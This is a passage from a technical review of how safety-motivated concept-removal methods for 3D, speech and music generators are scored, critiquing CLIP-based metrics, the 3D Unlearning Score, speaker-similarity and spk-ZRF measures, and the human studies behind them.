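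The face scenes give a second reason to doubt the CLIP measure. Without protection, it counts none of their views as unsafe for any of the five prompts, including one that asks for a face "covered in blood". Yet the published pictures for that prompt show a bloodied face from several viewpoints. *3DEditSafe* also reports that unsafe edits looked stronger and more persistent on people than on other objects, but the CLIP results don't follow that order. The share of unsafe views is 68% for one person, 59% for the dinosaur, 39% for the other person and 0% for the face.

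The threshold itself may explain the missed faces. Unprotected views of the bear have an average similarity of 0.264, and 24% of them exceed the threshold. For the dinosaur, the average is 0.282 and 59% exceed it. The threshold probably lies between these two averages, which puts it above the face scenes' average of 0.250. A quarter of the test prompts therefore could not show an improvement, however well 3DEditSafe worked on them.

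Some evidence also favours 3DEditSafe. The published pictures show less gore after protection. The average similarity fell only to 0.237, well above the 0.16 at which the penalty stops, so the optimiser doesn't seem to have found an easy way to exploit errors in CLIP. The scene must also look right from many directions at once, which rules out some exploits that would work on a single picture. In Dream Fields, for instance, objects optimised from all sides had more realistic shapes than those optimised from a narrow range of angles.

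*3DEditSafe* also includes two measures that don't depend on CLIP. The first, preservation, is how much the rendered views differ from the original scene. Its average improved from 0.032 to 0.024. But where possible it covers only the area outside the edited object, so it usually can't show whether the object still looks injured.

The second is the artifact score, which combines fine-grained visual noise with saturated red left over from violent prompts. Because 3DEditSafe also removes strongly red pixels directly, this measure isn't fully independent of the intervention either. The score still got slightly worse, rising from 0.120 to 0.130. Less blood but more noise could produce that result, and the paper acknowledges visible artifacts. It also describes a test of edit quality on ten harmless prompts but gives no figures.

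3DEditSafe probably removes some gore, but the 45% drop in unsafe views is not a reliable estimate of how much. *3DEditSafe* calls for human studies. With 20 prompts and three methods, people would need to judge only 60 scenes.

### Different encoders with the same errors

The usual remedy is to score with a held-out encoder, which the developer does not use in the generator, the intervention or the selection of test items. How much this helps depends on how much the held-out encoder's errors differ from those of the encoder that shaped the outputs.

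In the earlier example, selection lowered the first encoder's score by 4 points, of which 1 was harm and 3 were error. Suppose a second encoder is equally accurate, with S′ = H + E′, and let c be the correlation between the errors E and E′. Its score for the selected outputs falls by 1 + 3c:

| Correlation between errors | Fall in the first score | Fall in the held-out score | Actual fall in harm |
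|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

A held-out encoder measures the improvement correctly only if its errors are unrelated to those of the system's encoder. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the measured improvement is still 2.5 times its true size.

Encoders trained on similar data may well share errors. Suppose that most pictures captioned with the word "blood" come from horror films and are dark. Two encoders trained on those pictures could learn to treat darkness as a sign of blood. An edit that brightened the scene would then lower both encoders' scores for blood without removing the blood. Both encoders would also miss any distinction that the captions leave out. Similarly, a new motion encoder trained on HumanML3D would miss distinctions absent from that dataset's captions, even if no intervention had used the encoder.

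Jain and colleagues thought objects optimised with LiT looked the most detailed, yet these scored no better with CLIP B/32 than objects optimised with CLIP B/16. They suggested that CLIP B/32 might favour the CLIP B/16 objects because the two encoders had the same training data. CLIP B/16 may have a similar bias, since it gave 74.2% to the CLIP B/32 objects, which looked overly smooth and simplified, and only 66.7% to the LiT objects. That difference is about two standard errors, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

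A tester can check for shared errors using ordinary outputs that people have rated. If two encoders' errors are unrelated, the correlation between their scores should equal the product of their correlations with people's ratings. The two versions of CLAP that Takano and colleagues tested each had a correlation of about 0.28 with listeners' ratings, so if their errors were unrelated, their scores should have a correlation of about 0.08. A much higher figure would mean that they tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement between them adds little evidence. This check can't detect errors that appear only after optimisation.

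Agreement between less closely related encoders is more informative, especially about large changes. When Jain and colleagues added their main improvements to a basic version of Dream Fields, the CLIP B/32 score rose from 31.4% to 59.8% and the LiT score from 10.8% to 34.6%. LiT was independent, in both weights and training data, of CLIP B/16, the encoder that guided the optimisation, so the objects almost certainly did improve. But the two scores conflicted on whether one smaller change, a new way of encoding positions, had helped at all, and they gave very different estimates of how many final objects matched their captions.

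### Checking the score against people

When a system and its evaluator share an encoder, human raters can provide a judgment that doesn't depend on that encoder. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022) introduced unCLIP, an image generator built on CLIP embeddings. Its developers chose the sampling settings with a CLIP-based predictor of how realistic people would find an image, but used human raters for the final comparison with GLIDE. The better version of unCLIP won 48.9% of the comparisons for realism and 45.3% for fit to the caption, so it was no better than GLIDE on either criterion. Any bias from CLIP could have affected the choice of settings, but not how the raters judged the resulting images.

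A small human study could test whether the same score corresponds to the same level of harm before and after a safety intervention. A tester would pair outputs from the unedited and edited models, matched by prompt and score, and ask people which output in each pair is more harmful. If the intervention only selects outputs by their score, the two groups should look equally harmful on average. If the edited model's outputs look more harmful, the intervention has lowered the score partly by exploiting the encoder's errors.

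For 3DEditSafe, this could mean comparing protected and unprotected views that both score about 0.25. If an intervention is so strong that every edited output scores lower than every unedited one, there are no pairs to match, and people have to rate the edited outputs directly.

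## Scoring 3D objects from several views and with several evaluators

Scores based on rendered views depend on the cameras and do not separate an object's shape from its surface. If an edit changes a knife's surface from steel to pink fur, the rendered views probably match the word "knife" less well. A tester who relies on CLIP would then report some suppression, even though a 3D printer would still produce the blade, without the fur.

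Dziekan and colleagues designed the 3D Unlearning Score with both problems in mind and use it to test STAGE, their intervention for TRELLIS. Like UCE, STAGE edits the weights through which the prompt affects the output, and redirects the unwanted concept to a chosen substitute, the *anchor*. For example, a prompt for a wooden clock should produce a metal one, and a prompt for a cat should produce a chair.

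### How the 3D Unlearning Score works

The test covers 15 concepts in three groups of five:

- shapes: sphere, cube, cylinder, cellular lattice and torus
- materials: wood, metal, glass, stone and ceramic
- objects: car, cat, chair, table and teddy bear

STAGE fits each edit on 120 pairs of short prompts, such as "An analog clock crafted from wood" and the same sentence with "metal". The test uses 30 longer prompts per concept that were not used in the fitting. All the methods run on the same test prompts, with the same fixed seed for each prompt.

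Two evaluators score every object. CLIP compares four rendered views with the labels of the five concepts in the group. For shapes and objects, the second evaluator is Uni3D, an encoder that takes 10,000 points from the object instead of a picture. For materials, it is MINC-23, an image classifier restricted to the five materials in the test.

The calculation for one erased concept goes as follows:

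1. For each evaluator, find E, the percentage of the 30 objects in which it still detects the concept. CLIP and MINC-23 detect a concept if its label wins in at least one of the four views. Uni3D makes one decision per object.
2. Adjust for guessing. A random choice among five labels would be right 20% of the time, so forgetting is F = 1 − (E − 20)/80, kept between 0 and 1.
3. Measure preservation on the other four concepts in the group. Let A be the similarity between an object and its own prompt, and B its average similarity to the labels of the other concepts. The adjusted similarity is (A − B)/(1 − B). Preservation, P, is the average ratio of this quantity after the edit to its value before, with a maximum of 1. MINC-23 uses the classifier's confidence instead of a similarity.
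4. Combine the two evaluators' values of F by a geometric mean, the square root of their product, and do the same for P.
5. Combine F and P by a harmonic mean: score = 100 × 2FP/(F + P).

The score for a group is the average over its five concepts, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the three groups.

An unedited model has an F near 0, and a model that produces only noise has a P near 0, so both score close to 0.

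### A worked example

For the removal of wood, STAGE has an F of 0.60 and a P of 0.97. Dziekan and colleagues publish only these combined figures, so the detection counts below are invented to match them. Suppose that CLIP still finds wood in 17 of the 30 objects and MINC-23 finds it in 14:

- CLIP: E = 56.7%, so F = 1 − 36.7/80 = 0.54
- MINC-23: E = 46.7%, so F = 1 − 26.7/80 = 0.67
- combined: F = √(0.54 × 0.67) = 0.60
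- score: 100 × 2 × 0.60 × 0.97/(0.60 + 0.97) = 74.1

The published score is 74.3, which differs slightly because of rounding. In this example, both evaluators still find wood in about half of the objects, although a score of 74 could be mistaken for mostly successful removal.

The preservation score is sensitive to much smaller changes. Suppose a metal kettle has a similarity of 0.30 to its own prompt and 0.20 to the other labels. Its adjusted similarity is 0.10/0.80, or 0.125. If the edit lowers the kettle's similarity to its own prompt to 0.28, the adjusted similarity falls to 0.10 and the preservation score drops by a fifth.

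With 30 objects, F simplifies to the number of objects in which the evaluator does not find the concept, divided by 24. F can therefore be 1.00 even when the evaluator finds the concept in six of the 30 objects. STAGE has an F of 1.00 for cubes, chairs, tables and teddy bears. These concepts may have been removed completely, but an F of 1.00 would be a poor guarantee for a concept such as a gun.

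The harmonic mean also treats forgetting (F) and preservation (P) as equally important. For spheres, the OCE method has an F of 0.96 and a P of 0.57, while STAGE has 0.63 and 0.94. STAGE gets the higher score, 75.2 against 71.5, although OCE removed far more of the spheres. A developer removing something dangerous might well prefer OCE's result.

### Results for three interventions

Dziekan and colleagues compared STAGE with two methods built for image models, UCE and Orthogonal Concept Erasure (OCE; Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*). UCE adds a correction to the weights, while OCE rotates them, which changes their directions but keeps the angles between them. Dziekan and colleagues object that a rotation also preserves distances, so it can't move "cat" onto "chair" without moving "chair" somewhere else. STAGE finds the few directions (16 by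 default) in which the paired prompts differ and corrects each prompt according to its position along them.

| Method | Shapes | Materials | Objects | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 66.9 | 30.8 | 51.9 | 47.5 |
| OCE | 67.9 | 41.8 | 53.2 | 53.2 |
| STAGE | 77.7 | 56.4 | 67.7 | 66.7 |

STAGE beats OCE on 11 of the 15 concepts, and its average lead across all 15 is 13 points. The results vary so much between concepts that a 95% interval for that average runs from roughly 1 to 25 points, so the advantage is probably real but its size is uncertain.

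The averages also hide some bad failures. When STAGE erased cats, preservation fell to 0.22, meaning the remaining objects lost most of their match with their prompts. STAGE scored 34.5 on cats, about half of UCE's 69.6. Preservation was nearly as low for teddy bears, at 0.27.

UCE and OCE can normally protect a list of named concepts, but here they were run without one, which complicates the comparison. Dziekan and colleagues also tuned all three methods on the test prompts, so the final scores are somewhat optimistic. At its default settings, STAGE scores 60.1, still higher than the tuned scores of UCE and OCE.

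The most useful result for safety may be what happened when they edited only the first stage of TRELLIS, which sets the overall shape, or only the second, which adds the surface and fine detail. These are the scores for STAGE:

| Erased concepts | First stage edited | Second stage edited | Both edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 77.7 | 0.0 | 77.2 |
| Materials | 31.4 | 56.4 | 72.9 |
| Objects | 66.7 | 2.7 | 67.7 |

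Editing the second stage alone had almost no effect on shapes or objects. A weapon's function depends mainly on its shape, so an intervention that edits only the second stage would probably change a weapon's finish but leave it working. For materials, editing both stages worked best, but Dziekan and colleagues report the second-stage result in the main comparison because they had assigned stages to concepts by what each stage does, not by the scores.

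### When one view is enough

For dangerous objects, it makes sense to count a concept as present if any view shows it, because three of four views of a knife might show only the end of its handle. But each added view also increases the chance of a false alarm.

Suppose the detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless views. If its errors on different views are independent, all four views of a harmless object pass with probability 0.95⁴ = 0.815, so the detector flags 18.5% of harmless objects. The table also shows the benefit, for a detector that recognises a harmful object in 60% of views:

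| Rule | Harmless objects flagged | Harmful objects flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One view only | 5.0% | 60.0% |
| Any of 4 views | 18.5% | 97.4% |
| Any of 8 views | 33.7% | 99.9% |
| Any of 24 views | 70.8% | nearly 100% |
| At least 2 of 4 views | 1.4% | 82.1% |

Suppose an object counts as harmful if any view is flagged, and each view has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm. A perfect intervention tested with four views would then appear to leave 18.5% of the harm in place. To keep false alarms at 5% per object, the tester would have to reduce them to about 1.3% per view, usually by accepting more misses. Real views of one object resemble each other, so their errors are partly shared and the actual false-alarm rate per object lies between 5% and 18.5%. The tester can measure this rate by running the whole procedure on objects known to be harmless.

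The 3D Unlearning Score doesn't fully account for the number of views. Its 20% chance level is right for a single guess among five labels, but an evaluator that guessed independently on four views would pick the erased concept at least once in 59% of cases (1 − 0.8⁴). If an edit turned every object into a shapeless lump and CLIP labelled the views at random, CLIP's F would be 0.51, even though the concept was gone. Uni3D makes a single guess, so its F would be about 1.

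This may be part of the reason all three methods have their lowest forgetting scores on materials, where both evaluators use the four-view rule. Ceramic is the extreme case, with an F of 0.04 for STAGE, which can only happen if each evaluator failed to find ceramic in exactly one object out of 30. Perhaps the edit failed, or the evaluators tend to choose ceramic whenever one view shows a smooth, pale surface. Counting how often they choose it for unedited wooden and metal objects would help show which.

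The rule also favours an edit that produces a clear replacement. An object that looks like a chair from every side will seldom get a stray vote for "cat", but a shapeless lump might. After editing with STAGE, the evaluators recognised the intended anchor in 54.9% of objects, compared with 33.7% for UCE and 30.0% for OCE. A clear replacement benefits users, but it isn't the same as suppression, so it seems better to report it separately, as Dziekan and colleagues do.

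### How independent the evaluators are

TRELLIS and one of the evaluators both use CLIP, which could make the evaluation circular, but the appendix to *STAGE* largely rules this out. TRELLIS uses CLIP ViT-L/14, whereas the evaluator is OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, a smaller model trained on different captioned images (LAION-2B). STAGE also never optimises against the evaluator's score, whereas 3DEditSafe may have done so. The two CLIP models could still share some errors.

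Adding Uni3D is a clear improvement on using CLIP alone, because Uni3D doesn't depend on camera positions. Taking the geometric mean of their F values limits the credit for fooling only one evaluator. If CLIP gives an F of 1 and Uni3D an F of 0, the combined F is 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. But the protection is only partial, since values of 1 and 0.25 give a combined F of 0.5 even though the second evaluator still detects the concept in 24 of 30 objects. For a harmful concept, the lower of the two values would be a safer summary. Dziekan and colleagues also tried the minimum, and STAGE still came first by at least 11 points.

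Uni3D does not isolate shape either, because each of its points has a colour. To check whether the fur-covered knife was still shaped like a knife, a tester could set all the points to grey and run Uni3D again. There is no 3D evaluator for materials, since CLIP and MINC-23 both work on images.

Before any edit, CLIP and Uni3D chose the same label for about 98% of shapes and objects. High agreement was expected because the test items were selected for it. For each concept, Dziekan and colleagues generated objects from a pool of about 200 prompts, trying up to ten seeds for each, and kept the first 30 prompt-and-seed pairs that both evaluators recognised. After the edits, the evaluators agreed on 72% to 74% of shapes and objects.

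The material results give some idea of how much the choice of views matters. Each item had been selected using a single view, from which CLIP and MINC-23 both recognised the right material. When Dziekan and colleagues averaged over four views of the same unedited objects, the two evaluators agreed on only 77% of them.

Selecting items this way ensures that every prompt is eligible, but reusing the selected seeds can exaggerate forgetting, as described earlier for paired tests. Reusing them also lowers measured preservation, because Dziekan and colleagues chose the objects in the preservation test as good matches too.

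The selection also leaves out every cat that either evaluator failed to recognise. If an intervention removed typical cats but not unusual ones, the test would miss the failure, and for weapons the unusual designs may matter most.

### Harmless concepts as stand-ins

None of the 15 concepts is harmful. Using harmless concepts is practical because the evaluators recognise spheres and cats reliably and anyone can publish the resulting files. It also led to a finding about the two stages of TRELLIS that probably carries over to weapons, since it depends on how the generator divides its work.

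The scores carry over less well. CLIP only has to distinguish a cat from a car, a chair, a table or a teddy bear. A fair test for knuckle-dusters would include drawer handles and bicycle parts among the alternatives, since the geometry classifiers that Liu and colleagues tested also had difficulty with look-alikes. Dziekan and colleagues acknowledge that finer concepts would need new benchmarks, which could distinguish removing an attribute from changing closely related ones.

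Harm can also depend on an object's exact dimensions, which the test does not capture. A cat with slightly wrong proportions is still a cat, but a knuckle-duster with holes too small for fingers is much less dangerous, even though it would look almost the same in a rendered view. The test can also understate harm, because an ugly object that no evaluator recognises might still work.

The preservation test is also narrow. After removing wood, it checks metal, glass, stone and ceramic, but not whether the model can still make a recognisable cat. The cap of 1 applies to the average, so an improvement in one concept can offset damage to another.

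### Earlier work on forgetting in 3D

Wang, Ye and Wang (2025), in *Machine Unlearning in 3D Generation*, describe their study as the first on the subject. They worked with Zero123 and Zero123XL, which take a picture of an object and generate pictures of it from other angles. They mainly aimed to protect privacy, for example by preventing the reconstruction of a proprietary design. They tested redirecting an object to something else and forgetting only part of it, and judged the method on how accurately it removed the target, how good the remaining output was, and how long it took. Skipping repeated computation for similar views made the method 30% faster.

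These models output images, so their scores describe images. Dziekan and colleagues point out that the method does not change the later step that turns the views into a 3D object. A tester would have to run that step and examine the resulting object before concluding that the shape was gone. *SUGAR* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) addresses the related problem of removing particular people's identities from face-generating models that use an internal 3D representation but, like the models above, output images.

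### Agreement with human judgments

Dziekan and colleagues did not have people rate the objects. Other studies have compared automatic 3D scores with human judgments, mostly of quality and fit to the prompt. How closely the two agree depends heavily on whether the scores rank models or individual objects.

Automated scores can agree very closely with human preferences when ranking models. *3DCodeBench* (2026) tested 12 AI models that build objects by writing code. It scored the similarity of rendered views using SigLIP-2, a newer CLIP-type encoder, and these scores had a correlation of 0.964 with human preferences. Even with only 12 models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.87 to 0.99.

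For single objects, the CLIP score's correlation with human ratings is much weaker. *DB-3DME* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected human ratings from 1 to 3 for 2,619 generated meshes. The CLIP score correlated at 0.228 with ratings of how well an object fitted its prompt, and at 0.074 with ratings of its geometry. CLIP was at a disadvantage because it received 24 views tiled into one picture, which leaves little detail in each. AI judges given the same tiled picture mostly did better, but their best correlations were only 0.483 for prompt fit and 0.370 for geometry.

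This matters more for STAGE's preservation score than for its forgetting score. Telling a cat from a car is easier than rating how good a generated cat is, and the preservation score relies on small differences in similarity.

In *3DGen-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 47 trained annotators compare pairs of objects made from the same prompt. For text-to-3D models, CLIP agreed with the annotators' choices at a rate of 0.661, where 0.5 is chance, and a scorer trained on such choices reached 0.725. OpenShape, a point-cloud encoder broadly similar to Uni3D, reached 0.501.

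That last figure may be an artefact of the scoring formula rather than evidence against point-cloud encoders. Zhang and colleagues turned each pair of scores into a win probability and gave credit in proportion to it. If a metric's scores for two objects differ by 0.1 and aren't rescaled, the formula gives the higher-scoring object a win probability of only 0.525. That would also be the agreement for a metric that ranked every pair correctly by that margin. OpenShape's agreement was between 0.500 and 0.502 on all five criteria, which suggests that its scores were too close together for this measure. It would be fairer to count how often OpenShape gave the higher score to the object annotators preferred.

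Image-based evaluators can also miss damage to a mesh. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *A Cross-Model VLM-Judge Protocol for Single-Image 3D Mesh Quality*, deleted faces from meshes made by two generators and showed the results to AI judges. With TripoSR, whose meshes are closed, the judge preferred the intact version 80% of the time. With Stable Fast 3D, whose meshes are open shells, it preferred the intact version only 40% of the time, probably because the holes were hard to see. CLIP similarity agreed with the judge on 48% of pairs, no better than guessing, and simple geometry checks agreed on 62%. Asaria and colleagues did not compare the judge's verdicts with people's. They also discarded about 26% of the verdicts because the judge's preference changed when the two objects swapped places.

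More views don't necessarily help such a judge. In *3D-DefectBench*, Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2026) tried 84 combinations of views, image types and instructions on 1,006 objects that people had labelled for defects such as missing or fused parts. Six ordinary colour views worked about as well as denser sets or views with added depth information. A judge that sees six views together makes one decision per object, so its false alarms don't accumulate across views as they do under the any-view rule. But even the best of the 12 AI judges they compared agreed with the reference labels less well than trained people, who could rotate the object and zoom in.

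Surface appearance can also affect human judgments of 3D objects. *Gen3DEval* (2025) notes that when people compare how well two objects fit a prompt, which one looks better sometimes influences their choice. Raters could therefore mark a crude, badly coloured knife as a poor match for "knife". Zhang and colleagues showed their annotators each object as three rotating videos, one with full texture, one with bare geometry and one with colours that show which way the surface faces. Raters could see from the bare geometry that the fur-covered knife still has a blade.

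## Removing a voice or a musical style

Researchers who remove a voice from a model have a much clearer target than those who remove violence, because a voice belongs to one person, while people can disagree about whether a kick is violent or a scream is disturbing. Speech collections label each recording with its speaker, and engineers have spent decades building software that checks whether two recordings come from the same person. Removing a musical style is harder to test, because nobody can say exactly where one artist's style ends.

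### Making a model forget a speaker

A zero-shot text-to-speech model can read a text aloud in someone's voice after hearing a few seconds of it, even if that person does not appear in its training data. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) edits one such model, VoiceBox, to stop it from copying ten randomly chosen speakers. Given a recording of one of the ten, the edited model should still read the text clearly, but in a different voice.

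When VoiceBox receives a text without a recording, it reads the text in a random voice. The main method, Teacher-Guided Unlearning (TGU), uses the original model to generate such a reading, then trains the edited model to produce the same reading when it also receives a forgotten speaker's recording. A simpler version, Sample-Guided Unlearning (SGU), uses real recordings of other speakers as the targets.

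*Speaker similarity* is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the supplied recording and the output, using an encoder trained to tell speakers apart. Kim and colleagues first tested their encoder, WavLM-TDCNN, on real speech. The similarity averaged 0.66 for 100 same-speaker pairs of recordings and 0.09 for 100 different-speaker pairs. The middle halves of the two sets of scores are far apart (0.57 to 0.76 and 0.02 to 0.17). Readers can therefore tell roughly what a score means, which is rarely possible with FID or MM-Dist.

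They also measured the *word error rate*. A speech recogniser transcribes the output, and the rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words in the text.

| Model | Similarity, forgotten speakers | Word errors, forgotten | Similarity, other speakers | Word errors, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited VoiceBox | 0.708 | 2.1% | 0.649 | 2.1% |
| Retrained without the ten speakers | 0.687 | 2.2% | 0.643 | 2.3% |
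| Selective KL | 0.179 | 47.2% | 0.408 | 5.2% |
| SGU | 0.194 | 2.5% | 0.523 | 2.6% |
| TGU | 0.169 | 2.4% | 0.631 | 2.5% |

The retrained model copies the ten speakers almost as well as the unedited one, because it can copy voices that were not in its training data. Retraining removes the influence of the speakers' recordings but leaves the ability that could harm them, so a retrained reference model is the wrong standard for this task.

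TGU reduced the similarity to the level of two different people and did very little harm to other speakers. Collateral damage is most likely for speakers whose voices resemble a forgotten one, but their similarity fell only from 0.637 to 0.622 with TGU, compared with 0.411 with SGU.

### Why low similarity is not enough

Selective KL trains the edited model to make predictions as different as possible from the original's when it receives a forgotten speaker's voice. The recogniser got nearly half the words in the resulting speech wrong, and Kim and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to produce noise, although its low similarity score of 0.179 would suggest success by itself.

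An edited model could also pass both tests by changing a forgotten voice in the same way every time. If it only raised the pitch, an attacker could lower it again. If it always substituted the same voice, that voice might belong to a real person. Kim and colleagues introduced a measure called spk-ZRF to test whether the replacement voices are random.

For each test text, the edited model reads it with a forgotten speaker's recording, and the original model reads it with no recording. A softmax function turns the two speaker embeddings into probability distributions p and q. With m = (p + q)/2, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is

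JSD = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

where KL(p ‖ m) = Σ p log(p/m) measures how far p is from m. The score is

spk-ZRF = 1 − average JSD

A score near 1 is supposed to mean that the edited model's voices are as random as those the original model produces without a recording. On the forgotten speakers, TGU scored 0.871, SGU 0.866, the unedited model 0.846 and selective KL 0.810. Because the unedited model scores this high while copying every voice it receives, only small differences between models are informative.

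A more serious problem is that spk-ZRF doesn't detect a fixed voice. An edited model that always used a voice at the centre of the random ones would score higher than one that used truly random voices, because a random voice is, on average, closer to the centre than to another random voice. The average squared distance to the centre is exactly half that between two random voices, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence behaves in much the same way for similar distributions.

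A more direct test would compare the edited model's outputs with one another. If the voices are random, two outputs should be about as similar as two strangers' voices, which score roughly 0.09 with this encoder. A fixed voice would score much higher. Kim and colleagues plotted the embeddings of TGU's outputs for eight forgotten speakers, and the points did not cluster by speaker. This suggests that the voices no longer depend on the speaker, but the plot doesn't measure how much they vary.

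### Whether listeners agree with the encoder

In a test with 25 people, Kim and colleagues played the supplied recording and the output, and asked for a rating of their similarity from 1 to 5:

| Speech | Forgotten speakers | Other speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited VoiceBox | 4.44 | 4.47 |
| SGU | 1.45 | 3.12 |
| TGU | 1.28 | 4.67 |
| Another real recording of the speaker | 3.89 | 3.70 |

The listeners' ratings broadly matched the encoder's results. Both showed that SGU and TGU stopped the copying, and that SGU damaged other voices. But listeners did not rate selective KL, the method for which the similarity score was most misleading.

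Listeners also rated VoiceBox's copies as more similar than real recordings of the same person. This may be because they were instructed to consider speaking style and background noise as well as the voice, and a copy can reproduce those too. On a separate scale from −3 to 3, listeners rated the sound quality of TGU's output for forgotten speakers 0.45 points below the unedited model's. The word error rate rose by only 0.3 percentage points, so it did not reflect most of that loss.

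*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) provides much stronger evidence on how encoders compare with listeners. Tang and Groh collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 people on whether two recordings came from the same speaker. The pairs included real speech, cloned voices and blends of two voices. Six encoders trained to recognise speakers had correlations of 0.60 to 0.66 with the share of listeners who answered "same", far above the 0.28 for the CLAP score. The best encoder agreed with the majority of listeners on 79% of pairs, while an average listener agreed with the majority of the other listeners on 73%.

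For cloned voices, though, encoders and speaker labels can overstate the danger that listeners will take a clone for the real person. When Tang and Groh paired a clone with a real recording of the same person, listeners answered "different" 41% of the time. For synthetic voices with high similarity scores, listeners also answered "same" less often than the results for real speech predicted. Thresholds set on real recordings may therefore not suit generated ones.

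These figures also give a realistic range for a suppression test. About 59% of responses were "same" for a clone of the right person, and 27% for a clone of someone else of the same gender, age group and accent group. If an edit lowered the share from 59% to 35%, it would have achieved 75% of what a perfect edit could (24 of 32 points). A developer who expected a perfect edit to reach zero would report only a 41% reduction. These clones all came from one commercial system, and the range would be different for another voice generator.

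An encoder's accuracy at recognising speakers poorly predicts how well it agrees with listeners. The encoder that agreed best with listeners in *VIPBench* had an error rate of 12% on speaker labels, while four others had rates below 2%. *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry* (2026) trained one encoder, ECAPA-TDNN, in seven ways and found almost no relation between its error rate and its agreement with listeners (a rank correlation of 0.11).

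### Suppressing a voice without retraining

TruS, the method of Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, leaves the weights unchanged. It intervenes while F5-TTS, another zero-shot model, is generating speech. First it averages the model's internal activations for 30 speakers who have not opted out. When a user supplies an opted-out voice, TruS finds the direction S, of length 1, from that average to the voice's activations X, and changes them to

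X′ = X − 1.2 (X·S) S

It does this only at the layers and generation steps where the voice differs most from the average.

| Opted-out speakers | Similarity before | Similarity with TruS | Word errors before | Word errors with TruS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 0.657 | 0.477 | 3.36% | 3.25% |
| Not in the training data | 0.668 | 0.488 | 2.03% | 3.26% |

TruS works about equally well on both groups, which matters because most people who opt out will not be in the training data. But it only partly suppresses a voice. On the speakers in the training data, SGU reached 0.106, which is probably close to the score for an unrelated voice. If so, TruS removed about a third of the removable similarity. Lee and colleagues also compared settings on these same test speakers. The similarity was 0.535 with 10 speakers in the average, 0.477 with 30 and 0.525 with 50, so the reported 0.477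 may be slightly optimistic.

A test of whether emotion survives compared 30 generated utterances for each of ten actors with the supplied recordings, using emotion2vec, an encoder for emotion in speech. The intervention lowered emotional similarity only from 0.732 to 0.723. That is encouraging, but interpreting it requires knowing what two recordings with different emotions would score. Speaker similarity on these recordings was only 0.217 before the intervention, so F5-TTS may hardly have been copying the actors' voices.

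TruS switches on only for opted-out voices, so by design it leaves other speakers' scores unchanged. In practice, a service would have to recognise the opted-out voices. Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, tested a filter that replaces the supplied recording with another speaker's if it resembles a forgotten voice. At the encoder's default threshold of 0.86, with only one forgotten speaker, the filter lowered the similarity for everyone else from 0.87 to 0.63. When they replaced only the forgotten speaker's recordings, that speaker's similarity also fell to 0.63, so the filter had given almost everyone another speaker's voice.

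The filter is also the only one of these methods whose scores come from the encoder it uses to intervene:

| Intervention | What it uses to change the voice | Encoder that scores similarity |
|---|---|---|
| TGU on VoiceBox | readings generated by the original model | WavLM-TDCNN |
| TruS on F5-TTS | F5-TTS's own activations | ECAPA-TDNN |
| Filter on StyleTTS2 | a WavLM speaker encoder | the same WavLM encoder |

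TGU and TruS avoid the circularity that a shared encoder would create. However, Kim and colleagues computed spk-ZRF with the same encoder as speaker similarity, so spk-ZRF isn't an independent check on TGU.

### Results on other models and after later requests

TGU has been much less successful outside VoiceBox. When Lee and colleagues applied it to F5-TTS, the similarity fell only from 0.657 to 0.510. Lertpetchpun and colleagues adapted it to StyleTTS2, where the similarity fell from 0.88 to 0.77 for one forgotten speaker. With 100 forgotten speakers, the similarity was 0.78 for them and 0.79 for everyone else, so the edit was no longer specific to the forgotten speakers.

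Raw similarity scores from these studies can't be compared directly because the studies use different encoders. With the encoder that Lertpetchpun and colleagues used, a score of 0.63 indicates two different people, while with WavLM-TDCNN, 0.66 is typical of the same person.

They also measured whether the output resembled another speaker on the forget list. With 15 forgotten speakers, the highest similarity to any of the other 14 averaged 0.91 after TGU, which they interpret as leakage. But the average was also 0.91 for the unedited model, and when they replaced the forgotten speaker's recording with one from someone outside the list. Comparing an output with 14 people and keeping the highest score seems to give about 0.91 whatever the voice, so this result is weak evidence of leakage.

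A later edit may undo a successful one. In *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) applied TGU to VoiceBox one speaker at a time, as a company would if requests arrived over several months. The first speaker's similarity fell from 0.721 to 0.164, but rose to 0.612 when TGU removed a second speaker, because training the model to keep copying everyone else restored the first voice. Their method, CORTIS, keeps later updates away from the directions in the weights that earlier removals used. With CORTIS, the first speaker's similarity was still only 0.172 after three removals. A developer therefore needs to retest every removed speaker after each update.

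### Making a model forget music

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *No Encore*, tried to remove chosen tracks from MusicGen, a text-to-music model. Their forget set was about 500 random tracks from Pond5, a stock library that supplied part of MusicGen's training data. Their retain set was MusicCaps, a collection of captioned music that MusicGen had not trained on.

The experiments tested two existing methods. Gradient ascent reverses normal training, so the model gets worse at using descriptions to predict the tracks it is meant to forget. Random labelling trains the model to associate each description with unrelated music.

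Kim and colleagues reported FAD, the CLAP score and a KL divergence. The KL divergence uses a classifier that assigns probabilities to labels such as "pop music", giving p for the real track and q for the generated one. The divergence is Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when both tracks get the same probabilities. On the forget set, they wanted FAD and KL to rise and CLAP to fall. On the retain set, they wanted none of the three to get worse.

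| Model | FAD, forget | KL, forget | CLAP, forget | FAD, retain | KL, retain | CLAP, retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3.334 | 1.229 | 0.349 | 4.905 | 1.445 | 0.280 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.866 | 1.158 | 0.351 | 9.458 | 1.777 | 0.226 |
| Random labelling | 3.875 | 1.227 | 0.320 | 9.933 | 1.696 | 0.239 |

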